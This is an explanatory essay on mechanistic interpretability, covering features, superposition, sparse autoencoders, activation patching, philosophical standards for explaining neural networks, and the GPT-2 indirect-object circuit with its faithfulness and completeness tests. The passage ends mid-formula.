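# What it means to understand a neural network's internals, and how explanations of them are judged and improved

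## Networks, features, circuits and the explanations made of them

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Most of the work now concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the process that trains a network, but they don't choose each step the network performs, as the author of an ordinary program does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. Researchers have to work these out afterwards by proposing an explanation, testing it, and quite often replacing it. It is hard to tell whether a better explanation is still to be found, and discussing that problem requires some vocabulary.

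### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are the numbers that stay fixed after training, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

A neuron is the simplest part of a neural network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero gives 5 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the input (1, 4). A layer is a set of neurons working in parallel, and its outputs feed the next layer. Training runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

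Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token's position a vector, meaning a list of numbers. This vector then runs through the whole network, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call it the residual stream. If h is the vector on entering a layer, the layer performs two additions:

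h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons. Attn is a set of attention heads. Because each step only adds, the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the parts, and a researcher can ask what one part contributed. A last set of weights converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

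Attention heads carry information from one position to another, which the MLP cannot do because it handles each position separately. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that key's position and adds to the residual stream at the current position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that one group of weights determines where a head takes information from, and a separate group determines what it takes and how it writes it to the residual stream. Each head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so many heads can write to the same vector without interfering with each other.

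### Why single neurons mislead

Explaining a network neuron by neuron, by noting what each one responds to, works for only some neurons. Vision models, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and to little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that have no apparent connection. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites several findings of this kind, including a 2020 study in which Geva and colleagues examined neurons in a small language model and found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. Sharkey and colleagues say attention heads have the same problem.

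The leading explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a small network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features occurred often, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

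The features in the pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully present also registers at a strength of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour, and at −0.81 along the two directions further off. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but the positive ones remain unless the network filters them out. Interference is worse when two features are present together, but if features occur independently at that rarity, this happens on only about 8 per cent of inputs. Each of the two numbers also responds to at least four of the five features. The trade-off between the number of features and interference is far better in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

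It is less certain whether this happens in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes superposition as a hypothesis. It cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong unit, researchers need another one, and most have settled on the feature: a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Often a feature takes the form of a direction in the space of activations. On this picture an activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum,

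h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the direction for one feature and each α says how strongly that feature is present. "This text is in French" might be one such direction, and "this is a refusal" another.

The definition of a feature is loose. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors considered three possibilities. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". It could be a property that humans understand, but that would exclude anything a network has discovered that people have not. They preferred to define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing a feature's activation should change the associated behaviour. They also warn that finding a direction that controls refusal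 does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

The standard tool for finding features without deciding on them in advance is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. In the basic version, training minimises

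‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises every feature in use, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. For a vector of 1,000 numbers, a dictionary eight times as large has 8,000 directions. Some later designs drop the second penalty and keep only the k strongest features, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

An SAE supplies directions but doesn't name them. To name one, a researcher or another language model collects the inputs on which that feature is strongest and guesses what they share. That guess is a small explanation, and it may be wrong. The directions are also open to question, since SAE features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

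### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, such as features and heads, together with the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out some behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. If a text contains the tokens A B C A B, a good guess for the next token is C, since C followed B last time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found how transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs do this. A head in layer one writes information about each token at the position after it, so the position of C carries a mark meaning roughly "B came just before". At the second B, a head in layer two has a query that matches this mark, so it draws information from the position of C and raises C's logit. Researchers call the layer-two head an induction head. Neither head could do this alone, so an explanation of the behaviour has to include the connection between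 them.

### Ablation and activation patching

A circuit diagram is a guess until someone tests it by intervening in the network. The crudest method is ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with a reference value, usually zero or the part's average over many inputs, then running the rest of the computation and seeing what changes. Zero is convenient, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero at that point during training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value itself.

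Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose the model stops answering "Rome" when the output of one MLP layer is ablated. The activations at that point also carry the information that the sentence is in English and that it states a location, and losing any of this could spoil the answer.

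Activation patching tests whether a particular layer carries a particular piece of information. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. Then she runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the chosen layer's output with the saved one, and compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". A shift towards "Paris" means that the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names, because the two sentences are otherwise the same. Repeating this for every layer shows roughly where the landmark affects the answer. To look for the parts that deal with language, she could instead patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro".

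The direction of copying also matters. If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run destroys the answer "Rome", the original activation was necessary. If copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run brings "Rome" back, the copied activation was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that neither result implies the other. Neither experiment will find a part that responds the same way to both landmarks, such as one that registers that the answer should be a place, however much the model depends on it.

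### What an explanation has to state

The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote. For practical purposes, though, an explanation that others can check has to state five things:

- the behaviour it is about
- the inputs on which the claim is supposed to hold
- the parts of the network involved
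- the role of each part
- how accurate the account claims to be

Barez and colleagues pin down the behaviour with a set of prompts and a numerical score M, such as the gap between two logits. The effect of a set of parts S on an input x is then the score of the intact model minus the score when reference values replace the activations of S:

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

An explanation has to specify the range of inputs it covers, because a patching result gives no evidence about prompts unlike those in the experiment. It has to state the role of the parts separately from the parts themselves because, as Hu and colleagues argue, an intervention can show that a part matters without settling which of several accounts of what it does is correct. It also has to state its accuracy, because readers otherwise cannot tell a failed explanation from one that was only meant to be approximate.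 According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

A researcher might study the third attention head in layer five of a model and report that it "handles names." Almost no experiment could refute this claim, because it would be true whether the head copies names, suppresses names that have already appeared, or marks where a name begins.

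Now suppose she writes this instead. "When an English letter opens with 'Dear' and a first name, and contains no other name, the model predicts that name after the closing words 'Thanks again,'. The third head in layer five causes this. It attends from the final comma to the name in the greeting and raises that name's logit. Patching in the head's activation from a letter to somebody else will switch the prediction to that person's name at least 90 per cent of the time."

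Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head copies the recipient's name when the model writes a letter. The way her explanation fails a test can show what to correct. If she patches the head's activation from a letter to Omar into an otherwise identical letter to Priya, Omar's logit should rise and Priya's should fall. Patching from another letter to Priya, on a different subject, should have almost no effect. If Priya's logit falls but Omar's does not rise, the head matters but does not copy the name, so she has its role wrong. If the switch works except for names that the model splits into two tokens, she has claimed too wide a range of inputs. If it works only 60 per cent of the time, other parts may also be carrying the name, in which case her list of parts is too short. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when a test refutes a hypothesis about a network, researchers must either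 divide the network up differently or revise what they say the parts do.

### Known weights, unexplained networks

None of these methods has to deal with missing data. Anyone who has a network's weights can read all of them, follow every multiplication on any input, and repeat the run exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Yet Barez and colleagues begin their survey by conceding that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

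Elhage, Nanda and colleagues took transformers with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, and rewrote the weights of each head as two tables. One table shows, for every pair of tokens, how strongly the second attends to the first. The other shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. The tables are readable, and they account for some of the model's mistakes. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because of how the two tables combine.

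But the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and a model with twelve heads has 24 tables. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues asked whether they now fully understood the model, and answered that it depended on what "fully understood" meant. In their view, the model's algorithm was no longer a mystery, but the tables still contained far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

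## What it could mean to understand a network

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues could write out what every weight in their one-layer transformers did, but they still could not say whether they fully understood the result. Neuroscientists had already faced this problem. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and all the training data, and raises the question of what it would mean to understand such a network. Nobody has settled it since. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls interpretability research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has a growing number of intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

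People often use "understanding a network" to mean one of five things: knowing the procedure that produced it, recovering the algorithm it runs, predicting what it will do on new inputs, compressing its computation into something shorter, or being able to build the same thing by hand. A very good explanation would probably provide several of these, so people tend not to distinguish them. The differences matter when deciding whether an explanation is finished, because it may fully meet one standard and fall far short of another.

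### Knowing the recipe

On the least demanding view, people already understand neural networks because they understand the code that trains them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture (which layers there are and how they connect), the objective (the error that training should reduce) and the learning rule (how the weights change in response to that error). Students who learn this in a course can build their own variants, whereas someone who had a trained image classifier but lacked this knowledge could do little with it except classify images.

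They don't expect much more because most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. Their example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a learner has to pick them up one at a time. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object contains a great many such facts, and any short description would leave most of them out.

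Lillicrap and Kording make the same point with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid losing by following three rules. For Go, they suppose 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, which gives 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. Singling out one game would take more than 5,000 facts, each ruling out half of the remaining games. However many rules of good play someone writes down, the rules left out still contain a lot of information. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs. These attempts could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the smaller networks either.

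Temperature and pressure describe a gas very well without reference to any single atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described in a similar way, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects of experience from birth onwards.

Grokking is a problem for the recipe view. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then, after a long period of little apparent change, quite suddenly starts to generalise. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at this point, as if it had replaced a large store of memorised cases with something more compact. The architecture, objective, learning rule and data are the same before and after, so someone who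 knew only the recipe could not tell what had changed inside. Lillicrap and Kording more or less accept this. They admit that nobody they know can say how a trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog, and they recommend studying the recipe as the best option for now, without ruling out that people will one day understand the trained network too.

### Recovering the algorithm

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Chris Olah and his colleagues, including Elhage and Nanda, compare their work to that of a programmer who has only a compiled program's machine instructions and works backwards to source code that a person can read.

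The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three questions about a machine: what problem it solves, what algorithm it uses, and what physical operations carry out that algorithm. For the induction heads described earlier, the problem is to continue a repeated sequence. The algorithm is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, and matrix multiplications carry this out. Olah and colleagues want to find the algorithms that networks use. Researchers already know any network's operations completely and can often guess the problem it solves.

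Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's ability to generalise is a reason to expect an explanation of it that people can read. A network can handle unseen inputs only if it has picked up some regularity in its training data, and a regularity by definition permits a shorter description. So a network that generalises has structure inside it for researchers to find. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of this learned structure the "ur-explanation", and they judge other explanations by how closely they match it. An explanation E is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate value sᵢ it gives for each layer i matches the network's activation xᵢ at that layer, over a stated set of inputs.

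Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker standard because it only requires the final outputs to match. One program may sort a list by swapping neighbours and another by repeatedly pulling out the smallest item. Both return the same sorted list, so a description of the first program is behaviourally faithful to the second but wrong about how the second works.

The argument from generalisation shows at most that some structure exists, not that people can understand it. A network might compute with what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms. They call the opposite hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of a network's important behaviour. They say that they have no argument for it yet, and that a disproof should make interpretability researchers reconsider their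 work.

### Predicting what the network will do

Prediction is an attractive standard because anyone can check it. A researcher uses an explanation to predict what the network will do on inputs she hasn't tried, and then somebody runs the network on them. If an explanation never predicts a new case correctly, there is little reason to accept it. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, whose view Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt with some changes, counts the ability to predict future data among the marks of understanding.

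But someone can predict a network's outputs without understanding it. A second copy of the weights predicts every output of the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to an oracle's, which people can trust only because of the oracle's record. They also give an example in which reports of shark attacks predict above-average ice-cream sales with 85 per cent confidence. Presumably hot weather leads more people both to swim and to buy ice cream. If nets stopped the attacks, ice-cream sales would not change, and the prediction would fail.

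Behaviour can still be useful evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to contrasting "behavioural" with "mechanistic" research. Different algorithms for the same task tend to fail on different inputs, so carefully chosen edge cases can help distinguish them. For example, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues traced the odd "keep … in bay" error to the weights. The explanation "the head learns common phrases" would not, by itself, give any reason to expect that error.

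### The microprocessor experiment

Neuroscientists usually can't check whether their methods explain a brain correctly, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its circuit, which contains 3,510 transistors of the main type, accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of the chip. They simulated ten seconds of each game and could record or disturb any transistor.

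They also described in advance what a satisfying answer would look like, using the explanation of a processor that computer science undergraduates learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out. To add two numbers, the arithmetic unit takes them from registers (small stores inside the chip) and puts the result back. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

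In the equivalent of an ablation experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into the "on" state, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. It stopped two games in another 200 cases and only one game in 186. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.) The transistors in the last group do general jobs, such as forming part of an adder, that only one game happened to need. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might well conclude, wrongly, that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

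The other methods gave results of the same kind:

- A few transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to light. None of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed is directly involved in setting that brightness.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms that looked quite like brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
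- A statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's found, correctly, that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. In Pitfall it found no influence in the other direction, although there is one.
- A method that boils all the activity down to six signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording had picked the number six by hand, because it gave the most interpretable results.

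The study is uncomfortable because its findings looked much like published findings about brains. Some were even true, such as the finding that the chip has a clock. But a person could know all of them and have no idea that the chip fetches and carries out instructions. A shortage of data doesn't explain this failure, because Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip. If methods return plausible structure even when they miss how a system works, then plausible structure is weak evidence that anyone has found out how it works.

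The study has limits as a guide to neural networks, some of which Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Starting up a video game uses a large part of the processor at once. They think disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they could have controlled which instruction the chip was executing. Interpretability researchers have that sort of control, at least in simple cases. For example, the prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre differ in one fact, so a patch from one to the other isolates it. Jonas and Kording add that it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have looked for one. Interpretability researchers have less to go on here, because no engineer put such parts in a neural network. The chip also has a tidy hierarchy of modules, and Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody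 knows whether the brain has one. Nobody knows whether a large language model has one either. Even with these limits, Jonas and Kording's practical advice still holds, which is to try a method on a system whose workings are known before trusting it on one whose workings are not.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability should accept only explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

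A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, which takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that includes a procedure for choosing tokens and often tools, hidden prompts or several networks. An explanation based on the reasoning a chatbot writes out before it answers is therefore system-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the requirement that explanations be model-level as partly a result of how the field happened to develop. The requirement also has a drawback, because people interact with whole systems, and a feature inside the model may only be a pointer to something stored elsewhere in the system.

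"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes, but there is no aether. It is less clear how to tell whether a feature exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether an activation h(x) represents a property Z of the input x:

- Information: h(x) carries enough information about Z for a separate classifier to read Z from it.
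- Use: removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: patching in the information from another input makes the network more likely to treat x as having Z when it does not.

The chip's brightness-sensitive transistors show why the information test is not enough by itself. One could estimate a pixel's brightness from their activity, even though the transistors had no direct part in producing it.

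A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without a gap. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate more strongly, which increases their average spacing, so the rod lengthens. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" doesn't qualify, because it cites a law instead of giving the steps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things but also has no steps. A statement of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, doesn't qualify either.

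Finally, it must be possible for an observation to show that the explanation is wrong. The claim that an attention head "handles names" does not meet this requirement, for the reasons given earlier.

These conditions exclude, for example, the claim that a certain transistor produces Donkey Kong. The claim names a real part, and running more games could refute it, but it leaves out every step between the transistor and the picture on the screen. The conditions can't rank two explanations that both satisfy them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave that for separate work. They also accept that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than somebody who wants to slightly adjust its tone.

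Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one correct explanation, the ur-explanation, but Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single true way to divide up a complex system. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as one simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both accounts are mechanistic. Williams and colleagues would choose between such accounts according to what a researcher wants to do. The formal definition of explanatory faithfulness seems open to their objection, because it compares values layer by layer and so treats the network's layers as the units of explanation. An explanation that treated three layers as a single step would have nothing to compare with the two activations in between, but it might still be more useful.

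### Sketches, and how a thing could work

Philosophers of science were studying mechanisms before interpretability researchers adopted the term. They define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Carl Craver, who writes on explanation in neuroscience, distinguishes two ways an account of a mechanism can fall short.

An explanation may be only a sketch, with gaps that words such as "encodes", "processes" and "represents" tend to hide. "Layer one processes the context and layer two uses it to complete the sequence" is a sketch of the induction mechanism. The earlier account of the two heads replaces "processes" and "uses" with definite steps, but it still has gaps, such as what the layer-two head does if the token has occurred twice before with a different continuation each time.

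An account may also describe how something could work rather than how it does. A programmer could write a loop that scans back through the text for the last occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. The loop specifies every step, and on simple repeated sequences it would give the same answers as the transformer. But it's a false description of the transformer, which contains no loop and compares the current position with all the earlier ones at once.

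An explanation of a network can be incomplete, false, or both. A careful reader can often find the gaps by asking what each verb stands for. But reading alone can't show that a complete and coherent explanation describes a different mechanism from the one the network uses. Finding that out requires intervening in the middle of the computation, at a point where the two mechanisms would differ.

### Compressing the computation

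Wilkenfeld's main idea is that understanding something means having a compressed version of it. A table of a pendulum's positions could run to thousands of entries, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce them all. A list of random numbers has no shorter description, so there is nothing in it to understand. The idea fits grokking rather well, because the network becomes simpler at about the time it begins to generalise.

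Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the obvious difficulty that compressing a file into a zip archive does not help anybody understand it. They reply that explanations are the kind of compression that does help people understand. That is surely right, but it is circular as a definition of understanding.

At the opposite extreme, the slides *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* describe a "brute-force explanation", which runs the model on all the relevant inputs and records every step. This is completely faithful to the network but too long to be useful for many purposes, so explanations have to be judged partly by their length. It is less obvious what to measure the length of, a question researchers took up in an argument about a car.

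### A scholar and a Toyota

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq complains that interpretability researchers worry too early about describing every part of a network and about trading off the description's accuracy against its length. He says he doesn't understand how GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs to hear about combustion engines before a drawing of every plate and cable would be useful to him. Bushnaq wants a sketch of Python code that would be able to talk and that he could write himself, without any training process.

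Others have held versions of this standard, by which understanding a network means being able to build it by hand. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an "intermediate language" in which programmers could write a good image classifier or Go player directly. Jonas and Kording mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who thought that understanding a system means being able to repair a broken one. The standard is appealing because people can wrongly believe they follow an explanation, but they are much less likely to be wrong about whether they have written a working program.

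Several people who replied to Bushnaq doubted that the program he wants exists. One guessed that any short sketch would be disappointing, and that an illuminating account might exist but be tremendously complex. Another suspected that nearly every transformer is a vast pile of heuristics, with an elegant algorithm only where the task has one. A more sympathetic reader said he might be content to know the principles by which GPT-4 talks and to build a machine that talks in a toy language, since the full ability seemed to contain too much structure for anyone to build from scratch.

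Some proposed starting with the TinyStories models, small networks trained on simple children's stories. The one they discussed has a single layer and 21 million parameters. It writes grammatical English but doesn't keep track of events well. In one sample, a boy called Caleb is eating an onion when Caleb arrives with a magical lake. One commenter thought the model mostly relied on which tokens commonly follow one or two others, so understanding it might reveal little about GPT-4. Another expected that translating it into ordinary code would take tens or hundreds of megabytes. A third still thought it was worth trying, and suggested asking at the end whether there seemed to be a simpler explanation than the resulting code and tables.

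Even if someone wrote a program by hand that could talk, Craver's second problem would remain. The program would show one possible way to talk, but researchers would have to look inside GPT-4 to learn whether GPT-4 does it that way.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of a formal proof to measure an explanation. Someone who had worked on this method replied that Bushnaq had the wrong length in mind when he compared the full description of a network to the blueprint of a car. They argued that the thing to compress is the record of every step the network takes on every piece of its training data. For the 21-million-parameter model and a billion tokens, that would be something like 10¹⁶ steps.

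For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time has code that is about as short as it can be, but the record of what it does has a million steps. The formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, n(n + 1)/2, gives the same answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. Using the formula hardly shortens the code, but it removes almost all of the record, and knowing it is what most people would call understanding why the program gives that answer.

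There is another reason to prefer the record to the weights. When a network learns a small arithmetic task, a training script of a few kilobytes with a fixed random seed can exactly regenerate its hundreds of thousands of weights. The script compresses the weights very well, but it is just Lillicrap and Kording's recipe again, and it does not shorten the work of finding out what the trained network does on each input.

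The same reply also applies to the scholar. If he were shown that a spark forms when two pieces of metal are close enough together, and that petrol ignites and expands, a frame-by-frame account of the Corolla's motion would eventually convince him that a car can move. The only remaining difficulty would be holding the whole account in his head. Neural networks are also made of basic parts, in their case simple arithmetic operations.

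That last step is less convincing. Bushnaq already knows that GPT-4 can talk and that it does so by arithmetic, so convincing him that this is possible would not help him. All he is asking for is an account that fits in somebody's head. The two sides would also value different things. A rough account of combustion would delight the scholar, but it would not let him work out where any particular part of the Corolla is at a given moment, so it would replace very little of a full record of the car's motion. Another commenter asked Bushnaq how much loss of performance he would accept, over how wide a range of GPT-4's abilities, and in how many lines of code. Until somebody sets those numbers, nobody can tell whether a given Python sketch meets his standard.

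## Testing a circuit explanation and measuring what it leaves out

Researchers have set numerical standards for explanations of small behaviours in neural networks, but they haven't agreed on a standard for explaining something as broad as GPT-4's fluency. The most studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the circuit, proposed three criteria for judging it, and reported that it failed the hardest tests.

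### The circuit for indirect objects

The task is to finish sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

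*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy for the same model, 79.7 per cent, probably because it counts an answer as right only if the model ranks the correct name above every other token. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

A person could do the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do roughly this:

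| Class of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Write information about each token at the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first "John" and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | Get the same information by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
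| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what one head sends to a chosen destination without changing what it sends to other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names and no single right answer, such as "After Gary and Nora went to the office, Naomi gave a book to". Three heads had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. They then looked for the heads that affected the queries of those three, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way towards the input.

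Path patching shows that a head matters at a certain point, so Wang and colleagues needed other experiments to find out what it does there. To test whether the name movers copy any name they attend to, the team calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

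The S-inhibition heads seemed to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that reversed or scrambled one signal without the other, and patched in the heads' outputs from those sentences. The results roughly fitted a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if that signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. "Name" is 1 if intact, −1 if reversed and 0 if the name is unrelated. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the experiment gave −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". With only the name reversed, the formula gives 1.32 and the experiment gave 1.77, a poorer match. Wang and colleagues chose the two coefficients after seeing the six results, so the formula summarises those results and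 has not yet predicted new ones. But it does specify how much each signal contributes, which few circuit explanations do.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run a circuit C by itself, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the activation of every head outside C with that head's average over three-name sentences from the same template. This keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name belongs at a certain position, and removes the information about which name it is. F(C) is the resulting average logit difference, and F(M) is the same average for the whole model.

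Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, where smaller is better. The gap was 0.46 and the model's score was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of it. But this result also relied on the MLP layers, which they had left in place. When they knocked out every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that lists only one of them will reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. The omission shows up only when a researcher disables the listed sub-circuit, because the explanation then has nothing left while the model carries on as before. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete if, for every subset K of its heads,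 this quantity is small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

GPT-2 small has this sort of redundancy. Disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. The researchers repeated the path patching with the name movers still disabled, found that other heads were now copying the name, and added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as backups. They guess that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

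A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then ran a search that built up a damaging subset one head at a time, and it found gaps as large as 3.09, which is most of the model's original score. One such subset consists of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. The subsets mixed classes so often that Wang and colleagues could not tell what the circuit was missing.

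Minimality is the requirement that every head has some effect. For each head v, there should be a subset K such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

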